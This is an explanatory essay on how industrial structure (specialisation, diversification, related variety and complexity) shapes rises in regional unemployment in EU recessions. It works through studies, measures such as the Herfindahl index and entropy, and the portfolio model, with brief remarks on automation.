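# Specialised and diversified regional economies in recessions: unemployment in European regions and what it implies for automation

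## Industrial structure and regional unemployment: the terms and the measures

Recessions raise unemployment in some regions far more than in others. Between May 2008 and January 2013, the European Union's unemployment rate rose from 6.8% to 10.9%. The rise was very uneven across the 248 regions that Cappelli, Montobbio and Morrison compared in *Unemployment resistance across EU regions* (2020). Most German and Polish regions had small increases, and in some places unemployment never rose above its 2007 level. The largest increases were mainly in Greece, Spain, Ireland, Italy and the Baltic states.

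Industrial structure, the mix of industries in which a region's people work, is a common explanation for why some regions do worse than others in a recession. On this view, regions that depend on a few industries, or on simple ones, do worse than regions with varied and sophisticated economies. Industrial structure also matters for automation, since robots and AI threaten jobs in some industries more than in others, but most of the evidence comes from recessions, especially the one that began in 2008.

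That recession pushed unemployment up in two steps. The EU average rose from 7.0% in 2008 to 8.9% in 2009, and the rate increased in 90% of the EU's regions that year, according to *Unemployment in the EU27 in 2009* (2010). The later edition of *Unemployment rates in the regions of the European Union* gives an average of 9.6% for both 2010 and 2011. The average climbed again during the euro area's debt crisis, to 10.8% in 2013, and then fell for years. Krogstad (2018), of the Pew Research Center, put it at 7.1% in the first quarter of 2018, close to its 2008 level.

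The gap between regions followed the same course. Beyer and Stemmer (2015), in *From progress to nightmare*, tracked 131 regions in eleven western European countries from 1986 to 2013. The standard deviation of their unemployment rates, which is roughly the typical distance from the average, fell from 5.8 points in 1996 to 2.7 in 2007, then rose to 6.8 in 2013, the highest in the period. Beyer and Stemmer attribute about two fifths of the ups and downs in regional rates to Europe-wide swings, two fifths to national ones and one fifth to the regions themselves. Industrial structure could explain more than that last fifth, because regions also differ in how strongly they react to the same European swing, and their industries may be the reason.

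### Regions and the unemployment rate

Most studies of the subject use the NUTS 2 region as their unit. NUTS is the EU's system of statistical territories, and level 2 is the middle of its three tiers. The European Commission gives the population range for this tier as 800,000 to 3 million, but the system generally follows existing administrative borders, and then only the average size of the regions has to fall within the range. Andalucía, in southern Spain, has more than 8 million people, and Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, has fewer than 100,000. Latvia, Estonia and a few other small countries are single regions, so researchers cannot separate regional effects from national ones there. The EU had 272 NUTS 2 regions in 2013. It now has 244, according to *Number of NUTS units in the Member States of the EU* from Poland's statistical office (GUS), mainly because the United Kingdom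 has left.

Administrative borders can divide a commuting area. Eurostat's *Unemployment in the EU28 regions in 2013* (2014) gives an unemployment rate of 19.2% for Brussels and 5.5% for Vlaams-Brabant, the Flemish province around it. Many residents of Vlaams-Brabant work in Brussels. Statisticians count the unemployed where they live, while many industry figures count jobs at the workplace. Comparing the city's industries with its unemployed therefore matches jobs with partly the wrong people.

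The International Labour Organisation defines people as unemployed if they had no work in the week of the survey, could start a job within two weeks, and actively looked for one in the past four weeks. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a percentage of the economically active population, which is everyone who either has work or is unemployed by this definition.

People who stop looking for work drop out of both the numerator and the denominator of the unemployment rate. In a region with 1,000 active people, of whom 100 are unemployed, the rate is 10%. If 30 of the 100 stop looking, the rate falls to 70 out of 970, or 7.2%, though nobody has found a job. The rate falls by the same amount if the 30 move to another region instead. Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026), which puts the EU rate at 6.2% in October 2026, points to extra indicators for some of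 the people the rate leaves out, including part-timers who want more hours and people who are available for work but not looking for it.

Studies in this field often use employment or output in place of unemployment, but the three can move differently in the same recession. Employment is the number of people with jobs, or their share of the population. Output is the value of what a region produces, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP). Germany's GDP fell by about 5% in 2009, but its unemployment rate rose only from 7.5% to 7.7%, because many employers cut hours instead of staff. Employment can also fall without unemployment rising much, when people who lose their jobs retire, return to studying or leave the region.

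A study can reach different conclusions depending on whether it measures unemployment or GDP per head. Cappelli and colleagues tested two main factors that might protect a region, an educated population and a record of keeping up patenting in bad years. They measured education by the share of 25- to 64-year-olds with a degree or similar qualification. Regions with more graduates had larger increases in unemployment on average, but education had no significant effect once the researchers allowed for differences between countries. A record of keeping up patenting went with smaller rises in unemployment. When the researchers used GDP per head instead, education had a significant effect across all the regions and patenting did not.

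### Measuring the rise

Researchers also choose which period to measure. Resistance is how little a region's unemployment, employment or output worsens when the shock arrives. Recovery is how fast and how fully the region returns to its earlier level after the low point. Researchers often use "resilience" to cover both, together with a region's capacity to move into new activities afterwards, but a region can do well on one of these and badly on another.

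The figures for seven regions show how much the results depend on the dates compared. The 2008 and 2009 figures come from the earlier edition of *Unemployment rates in the regions of the European Union*, and the 2013 figures come from Eurostat. The last two columns compare 2013 with 2008.

| Region | 2008 (%) | 2009 (%) | 2013 (%) | Change in points | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 15.1 | 13.7 | 10.6 | −4.5 | −0.35 |
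| Dolnośląskie (Poland) | 9.1 | 10.1 | 11.3 | +2.2 | +0.22 |
| Latvia | 7.5 | 17.1 | 11.9 | +4.4 | +0.46 |
| Lombardia (Italy) | 3.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 | +4.4 | +0.78 |
| Andalucía (Spain) | 17.8 | 25.4 | 36.3 | +18.5 | +0.71 |
| Dytiki Makedonia (Greece) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | +19.3 | +0.93 |
| Kriti (Crete, Greece) | 6.3 | 8.8 | 24.4 | +18.1 | +1.35 |

Latvia had very poor resistance, as its unemployment rate rose by nearly ten percentage points in a single year, but by 2013 it had reversed more than half of that rise. Dytiki Makedonia, in northern Greece, seemed highly resistant in 2009, when its rate did not change. Four years later its rate was among the highest in the EU, and in 2018 it was still 27.0% (Eurostat, 2019). A study that stopped in 2009 would therefore rank Dytiki Makedonia above Latvia, but extending it to 2013 would reverse the ranking.

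Regions did not all enter the crisis at the same time. A 2016 study of 289 regions by Sensier and colleagues, as summarised by Cappelli and colleagues, found that a few entered it as early as 2006, while most felt its full effect only in 2009. Employment did not fall in about a third of the regions, had stopped falling by 2011 in another third, and was still falling in the rest. (Cappelli and colleagues switch from employment to unemployment partway through their summary.) To allow for the differences in timing, Cappelli and colleagues compare each region's unemployment rate in 2007 with its highest rate between 2008 and 2016. This measures only resistance, because it leaves out whatever happened after the peak.

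The choice of base year also matters. In 2007 the EU average fell by a full point to 7.2%, and rates fell in more than 80% of regions, most of all in those that had been worst off (Eurostat, 2009). Polish unemployment kept falling into 2008, so Polish regions look better against 2007 than against 2008. Dolnośląskie has a rise of 2.2 points in the table, yet Cappelli and colleagues place Poland among the best performers. Their main results held when they compared each region's peak with a projection of its earlier trend.

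Which of two regions had the larger rise in unemployment can depend on how the rise is measured. The rise can be given in percentage points or as a log ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, which expresses the rise in proportion to the starting rate. If unemployment goes from 4% to 8% in one region and from 12% to 20% in another, the second region has the larger rise in points (8 against 4), but the first has the larger log ratio (0.69 against 0.51) because its rate doubled while the second's grew by two thirds.

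Andalucía's unemployment rate rose by 18.5 percentage points and Lombardia's by 4.4, but Lombardia has the higher log ratio. Cappelli and colleagues use the log ratio, with its sign reversed so that a higher number means more resistance, and they list Lombardia among the regions that the crisis hit hardest. This is correct only in proportion to Lombardia's low starting rate.

Both measures are valid. The change in percentage points shows how many more people in every hundred active ones are out of work, which is what matters for hardship and for the cost of benefits. The log ratio is convenient when starting rates differ a lot, because a doubling counts the same everywhere. On this measure, the average region in the study by Cappelli and colleagues had a peak rate about 1.6 times its 2007 rate. The worst region's peak was about 4.6 times its 2007 rate, and the best region's was 22% below.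 Comparing results across the two measures can mislead. If specialised regions tend to start a recession with high unemployment, the log ratio will make them look less badly hit than the change in points would. Cappelli and colleagues reduce this problem by including the 2007 rate in their statistical model, so in effect they examine why regions that started from the same rate reached different peaks.

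### Measuring industrial structure

Specialisation has two meanings that people often confuse. Absolute specialisation is the concentration of a region's jobs or output in a few industries, and its opposite is diversification, where they are spread over many. Relative specialisation is how far a region's industry mix differs from the national or European average.

The usual measure of absolute specialisation is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all industries. If a region has 70% of its jobs in one industry, 20% in a second and 10% in a third, the index is

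0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

A region with a third of its jobs in each of three industries has an index of 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33. A region with a single industry would have an index of 1, and the lower the number, the more varied the region. Squaring gives the big industries most of the weight. In the region where one industry has 70% of the jobs, that industry accounts for 0.49 of the index of 0.54.

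Relative specialisation can rank the same two regions the other way round. One simple measure is the share of a region's jobs that would have to change industry to match the average mix. Suppose the country as a whole has the 70/20/10 mix. The region with an index of 0.54 then has no relative specialisation, while the region with equal thirds, the more diversified of the two, would have to move about 37% of its jobs. This matters in Europe, where services dominate nearly everywhere and a region with a large factory sector can have a more even mix of jobs than the average region and also a more unusual one.

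The Herfindahl index also depends on how finely the statistics divide the economy. If the industry with the 70% share is "manufacturing" and a more detailed classification splits it into two halves, the index falls from 0.54 to about 0.30, although the region has not changed. Index values from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same list of industries. The shares in the index may also measure something other than jobs. Cappelli and colleagues include a Herfindahl index in their model, but they compute it from patents in different fields of technology. For jobs, they include the shares of agriculture, manufacturing and construction, but no index of concentration.

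The index does not depend on what the industries are. A region with equal thirds in car parts, machine tools and metalworking scores 0.33, and so does one with equal thirds in car parts, hotels and fruit growing. But the two regions are very different for a worker who loses a job at the car-parts plant. Economists call the first region's mix related variety, because its industries use similar skills or knowledge, and the second's unrelated variety, because its industries have little in common. Researchers have to decide which industries count as similar, and the simplest way is to treat those in the same branch of the official classification as related.

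Economic complexity measures how many capabilities a region has. Researchers infer this from how many activities the region is strong in and how few other places are strong in them. A region that makes medical scanners, which few places can make, scores higher than one that grows potatoes. Complexity and diversification often go together, since strength in many activities raises the score, but a region can spread its jobs evenly over farming, basic food processing and simple textiles and still have a low score. A region that depends on one industry can also have a high score if that industry is hard to copy. The German region of Braunschweig depends heavily on Volkswagen, whose headquarters are there, and car making draws on many specialised skills. Its unemployment rate was 8.6% in 2008, 8.4% in 2009 and 6.4% in 2013. This is one region in a country that did well, so it proves little about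 specialisation in general, but it shows that a region can depend heavily on one industry without having a bad recession.

### The claim and the four views

The popular claim that specialised and simple economies suffer more unemployment in recessions combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that unemployment rises more in regions whose jobs are concentrated in few industries than in varied regions. The second is that it rises more in regions with low complexity. Both are about the rise in unemployment, so a high level is not evidence for them. Berlin, for example, had higher unemployment in 2008 than Crete did in 2009, but Berlin's rate was falling. Evidence about employment or output counts only indirectly, for the reasons above. Even a clear pattern would not show that the industries cause the difference, because specialised regions may also be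 poorer, more remote, or in countries that had a worse crisis.

There are four competing views on whether the pattern exists and why. The first is that a varied economy spreads risk, because when orders collapse in one industry, the others keep their staff and total employment in the region changes less. The second is that variety helps only if laid-off workers can find nearby industries that use their existing skills, so only related variety matters. The third is that complexity matters most, because a region with many rare capabilities can use them to make new products when demand for the old ones disappears. The fourth is that variety itself matters little, and that how a region fares depends mostly on which industries it has, such as construction or public services, and on which country it is in.

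## The first view: a varied economy spreads the risk

Economists were looking for a stabilising effect of industrial variety as early as the 1930s, but the usual argument for it today comes from finance. An investor who owns shares in many companies gets a steadier return than one who owns shares in a single company, as long as the companies do not all do well and badly together. Harry Markowitz set out the mathematics in 1952. In the 1970s the economist Michael Conroy applied it to regions, as Kluge (2015) recounts in *Sectoral Diversification as Insurance against Economic Instability*. Conroy treated the region as the investor and its industries as the shares. Each industry provides jobs but also brings some risk, because its number of jobs goes up and down.

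### The portfolio model

Suppose that industry i has a share sᵢ of the region's jobs and that its employment grows by gᵢ in a year. The region's employment growth g is then the sum of sᵢgᵢ over all its industries. The variance of g, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

Var(g) = Σ sᵢ² Var(gᵢ) + Σ sᵢsⱼ Cov(gᵢ, gⱼ),

where the second sum runs over every ordered pair of different industries i and j.

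The formula becomes much simpler if every industry has the same variance σ² and every two industries have the same correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the ups and downs of one industry have no connection with those of another, and a correlation of 1 means that they move in step. The first sum is then σ² times the sum of the squared shares, which is the Herfindahl index H. In the second sum every covariance equals ρσ². The products sᵢsⱼ add up to 1 − H, because the shares together make 1, and the square of their total is H plus all those products. So

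Var(g) = σ²[H + ρ(1 − H)] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)H].

The table uses σ = 6%, meaning that an industry's yearly employment growth is typically about 6 percentage points from its average. It gives the standard deviation of regional employment growth for the two regions from the previous section (one with jobs split 70/20/10, the other with equal thirds) and for the two extremes.

| Correlation between industries | One industry (H = 1) | 70/20/10 (H = 0.54) | Equal thirds (H = 0.33) | Countless tiny industries (H near 0) |
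|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% | near 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.8 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

If industries are independent, the region with equal thirds is clearly steadier. At a correlation of 0.8 between industries, it has almost no advantage, and even an unlimited number of industries would lower the figure only from 6.0% to 5.4%.

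The reason is that each industry's growth has two parts. One part, such as the effect of a credit crunch, is common to all industries and has a variance of ρσ². The other, such as the effect of a new foreign competitor, belongs to the industry alone and has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². Across a region, the industries' own parts partly cancel out, but the common part does not. They cancel more if jobs are spread evenly. Variety therefore protects a region against shocks to single industries, and far less against a general slump. If the largest industry in the 70/20/10 region loses a tenth of its jobs, the region loses 7% of its employment. If one industry in the region with equal thirds loses a tenth of its jobs, that region loses 3.3%. If every industry loses 5% of its jobs, both regions lose 5%.

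The model predicts that specialised regions will differ more from one another in a recession, with some doing much worse than average and some much better. It does not quite imply the popular claim that unemployment rises more in specialised regions. The model treats all industries alike, so a specialised region is as likely to depend on an industry that holds up as on one that collapses. In a slump that takes 5% off employment in the average industry, with σ at 6% and ρ at 0.8, the 70/20/10 region would typically lose between 3% and 7% of its jobs and the region with equal thirds between 3.5% and 6.5%, but the average loss is the same. The popular claim requires a further assumption, for instance that regions tend to specialise in industries that recessions hit hard, or that people who lose their jobs in a specialised region have fewer places to go.

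Real industries also differ in risk, which is Kluge's main objection to using the Herfindahl index for this purpose. The index gives the same value to a farming region and a city full of service jobs if their largest sectors are the same size and the rest of their economies match. To become more "diversified", the city would have to move people out of steady service jobs and into factories. Suppose that public services have a standard deviation of 1%, manufacturing has one of 8%, and the two are uncorrelated. A region with 80% of its jobs in public services has an H of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.8%. An even split lowers H to 0.50 but raises the standard deviation to 4.0%, more than twice as high.

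Conroy's original method avoids this problem because it uses each industry's actual variance and covariances with the others. But Kluge reports a 1990 criticism that a portfolio variance calculated from a region's own fluctuations is close to being a measure of instability itself, so it is unsurprising that it explains instability well. Most researchers have gone back to the Herfindahl index, which is easy to compute.

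A region that spreads its jobs across industries also gives up some of the growth it could have had from its best industry, a loss Kluge compares to an insurance premium. Workers in specialised regions may be compensated for the extra risk. Diamond and Simon (1990), in *Industrial Specialization and the Returns to Labor*, found that workers in specialised American cities face a greater risk of unemployment and earn higher wages in return.

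### Vacancies in other industries

A second argument for variety is that it reduces frictional unemployment, which exists because matching job seekers with vacancies takes time. Most people cannot quickly move to another city, so they depend on local vacancies. In a varied city, one industry may be hiring while another lays people off, so people who lose their jobs in one can find work in the other. In a city with one main industry, the lay-offs come when hardly anyone is hiring.

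Simon (1988) tested this view in *Frictional Unemployment and the Role of Industrial Diversity*, using data on 91 large American metropolitan areas from 1977 to 1981. After adjusting for national shocks and the effect of each city's particular industries, the study found that unemployment was about 2.4 percentage points higher in the twenty least varied cities than in the twenty most varied. That is a big difference, since the national unemployment rate was roughly between 6% and 8% in those years.

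Simon removed national shocks, so the result applies to ordinary times. The mechanism works only if some industries are hiring while others are firing, and in a general slump most stop hiring at once. In an extreme case, unemployment could rise more in a varied city than in a specialised one. Suppose unemployment is normally 5% in the varied city and 7.4% in the specialised one, and a general slump raises both to 10%. Unemployment has then risen by 5 points in the varied city and by 2.6 in the specialised one, although the varied city was better off before the slump and no worse off during it. The argument also assumes that a dismissed factory worker can fill a vacancy in a hospital or a bank, which the second view disputes.

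Alfred Marshall argued the opposite in 1890, writing that workers are safer where their own industry has many employers, because someone who loses a job at one firm can go to another nearby without learning a new trade. This protects people when a single firm fails, but helps little when the whole industry is in trouble.

### Unemployment volatility in EU regions, 1980–2004

Most tests of the portfolio argument measure employment. *Unemployment volatility and regional specialization in the European Union* (Ezcurra, 2011) measures unemployment, so it is the most relevant of them to the popular claim. It covers 196 EU regions from 1980 to 2004 and relates the volatility of each region's unemployment (how much it varied over the period) to how specialised the region was.

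Ezcurra measured both absolute specialisation, with a Herfindahl index, and relative specialisation. Both measures use employment figures, because output figures would have required currency conversions. On either measure, more specialised regions had more volatile unemployment.

Neighbouring regions tend to have similar volatility, because people commute and firms trade across the border between them. A model that ignored this might attribute to a region's industries an effect that came from its neighbours. Ezcurra therefore used a spatial-lag model, which uses the volatility of neighbouring regions to help explain a region's own. The main alternative, a spatial-error model, assumes that neighbours are alike because of shared influences omitted from the model. The spatial-lag model fitted the data better in every case. If it is right, specialisation in one region also makes unemployment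 more volatile in the regions around it, which in turn adds to the volatility in the first region.

The result held when Ezcurra controlled for total employment, employment density, the economically active share of the population, economic growth, and how much the region's industry mix changed over the period. Controlling for total employment is important because large regions usually have more varied economies than small ones, and large labour markets match people with jobs faster. Without this control, it would be easy to mistake an effect of size for an effect of variety. However, none of these controls separates the effect of being specialised from the effect of specialising in a volatile industry.

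Ezcurra also tested whether the relationship is non-linear, for example whether specialisation does harm only beyond a certain point. The standard test is to add the squares of the two specialisation measures to the model, and these squared terms were not statistically significant.

Duran and Fratesi (2020), in *Employment volatility in lagging and advanced regions*, list Ezcurra's study and five others that found a significant stabilising effect of industrial variety, three from the United States and one each from Canada and Queensland, Australia. They add that the matter is still in dispute. Brunetti, Fiaschi and colleagues (2015), in *Volatility in European Regions*, found that the volatility of growth in GDP per head between 1992 and 2008 depended heavily on which industries a region had. It was also higher in regions whose output was concentrated in few sectors.

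### Volatility is not the rise in one recession

Volatility over 25 years and the rise in unemployment in one recession are different measures, and a region can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if a region's unemployment rate alternates between 8% and 10% for ten years, its standard deviation is 1 point. If another region's rate stays at 8% for nine years and jumps to 11.3% in a recession in the tenth, its standard deviation is also 1 point. The two regions are equally volatile, but the largest rise in unemployment is 2 points in the first and 3.3 points in the second.

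Measures of volatility include good years as well as bad ones. A standard deviation treats the fall in Berlin's unemployment after 2008 the same as a rise of equal size. Brunetti and colleagues built an index for GDP growth that separates swings below the trend from swings above it. Swings below the trend accounted for 41% of total volatility in East Anglia and 55% in Galicia, the lowest and highest shares, so about half of what studies of volatility measure is swings above the trend.

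Duran and Fratesi treat volatility and resilience to a single large shock as complementary subjects, and the portfolio model suggests why results for the two could differ. Over 25 years, most years are not recession years, and much of the movement in a region's unemployment comes from local problems, such as the decline of coal and steel in Germany's Ruhr area. Variety helps most against these problems and least in a general recession, when the correlation between industries is high. Ezcurra's finding can therefore be correct for 1980 to 2004 and still be a poor guide to what happened after 2008. *European Integration, Regional Specialization, and Asymmetric Shocks*, a study of NUTS 2 regions between 2003 and 2011, concludes that specialised regions outperformed diversified ones during the financial collapse, though its data cover industries within regions and do not measure unemployment.

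### Italian industrial districts, 2004–2008

Italy is a good place to test Marshall's argument against the portfolio argument because it has many industrial districts, local economies where many firms make the same kind of product, such as textiles. If Marshall was right, these places should do well despite their specialisation. Basile, Girardi and colleagues (2011) compared them with the rest of the country in *Sectoral Shifts, Diversification and Regional Unemployment*.

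They used 686 local labour systems, which the national statistical office draws around commuting patterns so that most people live and work in the same one. This avoids the commuting problem seen in Brussels. Because the areas are all in one country, national rules, including those on wage bargaining, cannot explain much of the difference between them. The outcome is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the unemployment rate between 2004 and 2008, so it is a proportional measure like the log ratio.

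Basile and colleagues measured specialisation with a Gini index of jobs across 43 industries, which is 0 if all industries are the same size and close to 1 if one industry has nearly all the jobs. They included a separate measure of how unevenly employment was growing across industries, because a place's mix of industries can change rapidly without the place being specialised.

Unemployment trends were worse where the industry mix was changing faster, although this result was only weakly significant (p = 0.06). In areas with low specialisation, slightly more specialisation was also associated with a worse trend, but in highly specialised areas the effect was no longer statistically significant. Basile and colleagues think that Marshall's advantages begin to make up for the lack of variety there.

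The averages for each type of area are less clear than either theory suggests. All the changes are negative because unemployment was falling.

| Type of area | Number of areas | Unemployment rate, 2004 (%) | Average change per year, 2004–08 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not specialised | 220 | 13.3 | −2.9 |
| Urban | 46 | 4.9 | −1.6 |
| Textiles, industrial district | 65 | 6.5 | −2.1 |
| Textiles, other | 35 | 9.1 | −0.8 |
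| Other typical Italian goods, industrial district | 75 | 4.4 | −1.1 |
| Other typical Italian goods, other | 57 | 4.9 | −0.6 |
| Heavy manufacturing, industrial district | 12 | 7.5 | −2.8 |
| Heavy manufacturing, other | 44 | 4.1 | −2.1 |
| All 686 areas (including ports, tourism and farming) | 686 | 8.9 | −2.2 |

Unemployment fell faster in the unspecialised areas than in any other group except the ports. But they started with much higher unemployment, and areas with high unemployment generally improved more in these years. In each of the three specialised industries, industrial districts did better than other areas with the same specialisation. Once Basile and colleagues accounted for starting unemployment, overall specialisation and the other factors in their model, nearly all the differences between groups disappeared. Only the textile areas outside industrial districts still did significantly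 worse than unspecialised areas. The industrial districts did neither better nor worse than unspecialised areas, so the results don't clearly support either theory.

Two features of the study weaken its support for variety. First, its estimates show that unemployment developed less favourably in densely populated areas and that urban areas did not differ significantly from unspecialised ones, although Basile and colleagues say that urban areas, like highly diversified ones, did better. Second, the model includes the difference between employment growth and labour force growth, which by arithmetic makes up nearly all of the change in an unemployment rate. The researchers correct for this overlap statistically, but if specialisation raises unemployment by destroying jobs, a model that already includes the change in jobs will miss much of the effect.

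The period from 2004 to 2008 was not a recession. The shock Basile and colleagues had in mind was the move of manufacturing to eastern Europe and countries such as China, which hurt some industries but not others. The portfolio model predicts that variety helps against such a shock, so the Italian results are compatible with the model but cannot show whether variety also helped in 2009.

### The problem of broad sectors

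Many regional studies have data on only a handful of sectors. Kluge had seven and Brunetti and colleagues had nine, and both count all of manufacturing as one sector. Critics can fairly object that an index built on such data misses most of the specialisation that people worry about, which is a town's dependence on a particular industry such as cars or steel.

Data on broad sectors can hide specialisation. Suppose that two regions both have a quarter of their jobs in each of four sectors, which gives both an H of 0.25. In one region, all the manufacturing jobs are in car making. In the other, they are spread equally over ten industries. In both regions, each of the other three sectors also has ten industries of equal size. Calculated from the detailed industries, H is 0.081 in the car region and 0.025 in the other. If employment growth in each industry varied independently with a standard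 deviation of 6%, total employment growth would have a standard deviation of 1.7% in the car region and 0.9% in the other.

The best reply is that a crude measure is more likely to hide a relationship than to create one. If an index places regions partly at random, it blurs the difference between specialised and varied regions, so the true link with volatility is probably stronger than the estimate. Using 43 industries, Basile and colleagues also found that specialisation, at least at low levels, went with worse unemployment. The reply fails if the errors are not random. Broad sectors such as construction and public services differ greatly in how steady they are, so an index based on them may partly measure which sectors a region has rather than how concentrated it is.

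Kluge measures diversification by how much each sector contributes to the yearly change in a region's output, whether up or down, rather than by the sector's size. This can reveal specialisation hidden in broad sector data, because a manufacturing sector that makes only cars will swing more than a mixed one and so contribute more to the change. The scale runs from 1, where a single sector accounts for all the change, to 7, where all seven contribute equally. Among 402 German districts and cities between 2000 and 2012, the lowest score was 1.8, in a place where manufacturing dominated the changes although it produced only 45% of output. The highest was 5.2. More diversified districts were not necessarily more stable, but they had less instability for the growth they achieved. The benefit was smaller where a district's economy depended mainly on its neighbours. These results are for output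 and are not direct evidence about unemployment.

Coarse data are most misleading when a study finds no effect, because there may be an effect among industries that the data lump together. Ezcurra found no bend in the relationship between specialisation and volatility across 196 large regions. Basile and colleagues found one using 43 industries and much smaller areas. The two studies measured different outcomes in different periods, so their results need not conflict. However, a region of two million people can look varied as a whole even if it contains several highly specialised towns.

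## The second view: laid-off workers need related industries nearby

Simon's case for variety assumes that someone who loses a job in one industry can take a vacancy in another. The second view is that the number of industries in a region matters much less than how many of the other jobs within reach need similar skills. A region may have dozens of industries, but a dismissed machinist benefits only from those that need machinists or offer work a machinist could soon learn.

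### From one job to the next

Suppose a car-parts plant closes and 1,000 people start looking for work in a place where other employers advertise 200 vacancies a month. If those employers are machine-tool makers and metalworking firms, the workers may have the skills for half of the vacancies. If they are hotels and fruit farms, the workers may have the skills for a tenth, not counting unskilled jobs at much lower pay. If a quarter of the suitable vacancies are too far away to commute to, the workers have 75 a month to apply for in the first case and 15 in the second. People who find nothing can retrain, take unskilled work, move away or stop looking.

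The speed of re-employment affects the unemployment rate as much as the number of lay-offs does. Suppose that each month a share s of people in work lose their jobs and a share f of the unemployed find one. The unemployment rate u stops changing when the two flows are equal, so that s(1 − u) = fu, which gives

u = s/(s + f).

If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 20% of the unemployed find work, unemployment settles at 4.8%. If only 10% find work, it settles at 9.1%, although employers dismiss people at the same rate.

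Many workers change occupation even in ordinary times. Joyez, Kali and Laffineur (2023), in *Occupational Coherence and Local Labor Market Performance*, followed nearly 1.1 million French workers between 2003 and 2015. More than 61% of them changed occupation at least once, either within a firm or by moving to another.

### Measuring how related industries are

The oldest method relies on the official classification, which divides broad branches of the economy into narrower industries. Frenken and colleagues introduced it in 2007. It uses entropy, a measure of spread that economists borrowed from information theory. If industry i has a share pᵢ of a region's jobs, the region's entropy is

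E = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ).

Entropy is 0 if one industry has all the jobs, and it rises as jobs spread over more industries, so it moves in the opposite direction to the Herfindahl index. Its advantage is that it splits exactly into two parts. If Pⱼ is the share of branch j, which is the sum of the shares of its industries, then

unrelated variety = Σ Pⱼ log₂(1/Pⱼ),

related variety = Σ Pⱼ Eⱼ, with Eⱼ = Σ (pᵢ/Pⱼ) log₂(Pⱼ/pᵢ).

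Unrelated variety is the spread of jobs between branches. Related variety is the average of Eⱼ, the spread of jobs among the industries within branch j, over all branches, with more weight on the bigger ones.

Take three regions that each have four industries with a quarter of the jobs. Their Herfindahl index is 0.25 in every case.

| Industries | Unrelated variety | Related variety | Total entropy |
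|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts, machine tools, metalworking, domestic appliances | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Car parts, machine tools, hotels, restaurants | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Car parts, hotels, fruit growing, hospitals | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the middle region, manufacturing and hospitality each have half the jobs, so unrelated variety is 2 × 0.5 × log₂2 = 1. Each branch has two equal industries, so Eⱼ is 1 in both and related variety is also 1. Under the portfolio argument, the third region is best placed because its industries are the least likely to decline at the same time. The first region is best placed under the second view, since a dismissed worker there has three other industries to try.

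The weakness of this method is that official classifications sort industries mainly by what they make. Slaughterhouses and bakeries are both in food manufacturing, while car factories and car repair shops are in different branches. Yet a mechanic could move between a car factory and a repair shop far more easily than a butcher could become a baker. The same problem arises with patents, where the method treats pharmaceuticals as no closer to chemistry than to transport, as Rocchetta, Iori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technological diversification and the growth of regions*.

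A second method avoids the classification problem by looking at where workers go. Suppose that 20,000 people in a country change industry in a year, that 1,000 of them leave car-parts firms, and that 800 of the 20,000 join machine-tool makers. If people chose their new industry at random, about 1,000 × 800 / 20,000 = 40 would go from car parts to machine tools. If 200 do, the flow is five times what chance would produce, which suggests that the two industries use similar skills. O'Clery, Flaherty and Kinsella (2019), in *Modular structure in labour networks reveals skill basins*, made this comparison with Irish tax records and found groups of industries among which workers circulate. Industries in groups with larger workforces tended to add more jobs, especially in services.

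Measuring relatedness by job moves has drawbacks too. People can move only between industries that exist near each other, so two industries that need similar skills but are in different places will look unrelated. The data are publicly available for only a few countries.

The third method uses patents, which are available for all of Europe and carry codes for the technologies they cover. It counts how often two technology classes occur in the same region. If 100 of 212 regions have patents in class A and 53 have patents in class B, the two classes would occur together by chance in 100 × 53 / 212 = 25 regions, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If they occur together in 40 regions, their relatedness score is (40 − 25) / 3.2, or about 4.7. A region's technological coherence is the average score between the classes in which it patents, with more weight on classes where it has more patents.

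Coherence is a poor guide to a laid-off worker's options because it is based on patents, and hotels, shops, building firms and hospitals employ many people but file few patents. A region can also score high by patenting in only a handful of closely linked classes, so a coherent region may be a specialised one.

### Related industries can also fall together

Industries that use the same skills often sell to the same customers or buy from one another, so a recession may hit them at the same time. In the portfolio model, this high correlation between industries removes most of the benefit of variety. Simultaneous layoffs also undermine the second view, because workers who lose their jobs at the car-parts plant will find that the machine-tool makers are cutting staff too. AI could cause the same problem if it affects related occupations at the same time.

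Even so, a region with related industries could do worse at first and better later. For example, a recession might add 8 points to the unemployment rate in a region with related industries, where 15% of the newly unemployed find work each month. It might add only 5 points in a region with unrelated industries, where 7% find work each month. The extra unemployment after t months is then 8 × 0.85ᵗ in the first region and 5 × 0.93ᵗ in the second. The first region is better off from the sixth month, and after a year it has 1.1 points of extra unemployment left, compared with 2.1 in the second. The region with unrelated industries would therefore look better in a study that measured resistance, and the region with related industries would look better in one that measured recovery. The example assumes that related employers start hiring again soon, and in a long slump they may not.

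*The resilience of regional labour markets to economic shocks* (Diodato and Weterings, 2015) models Dutch regions and separates these two effects. In the model, purchases between firms spread the shock from one industry to the next, and workers' moves between industries and between regions determine the recovery. The earlier version of the study, *The resilience of Dutch regions to economic shocks* (2012), describes the Dutch data used for both. Central regions with many service jobs recovered faster, probably partly because people there can reach more jobs without moving house. These recovery speeds come from the model, so they indicate how quickly workers could find new jobs, not how Dutch unemployment changed after 2008.

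The model implies that an industry's best neighbours share its skills but do little business with it. If a car-parts plant closes, a machine-tool maker that does little business with it can hire its workers, but the plant's main supplier probably can't. A count of related industries that ignores who buys from whom will therefore mix helpful neighbours with harmful ones.

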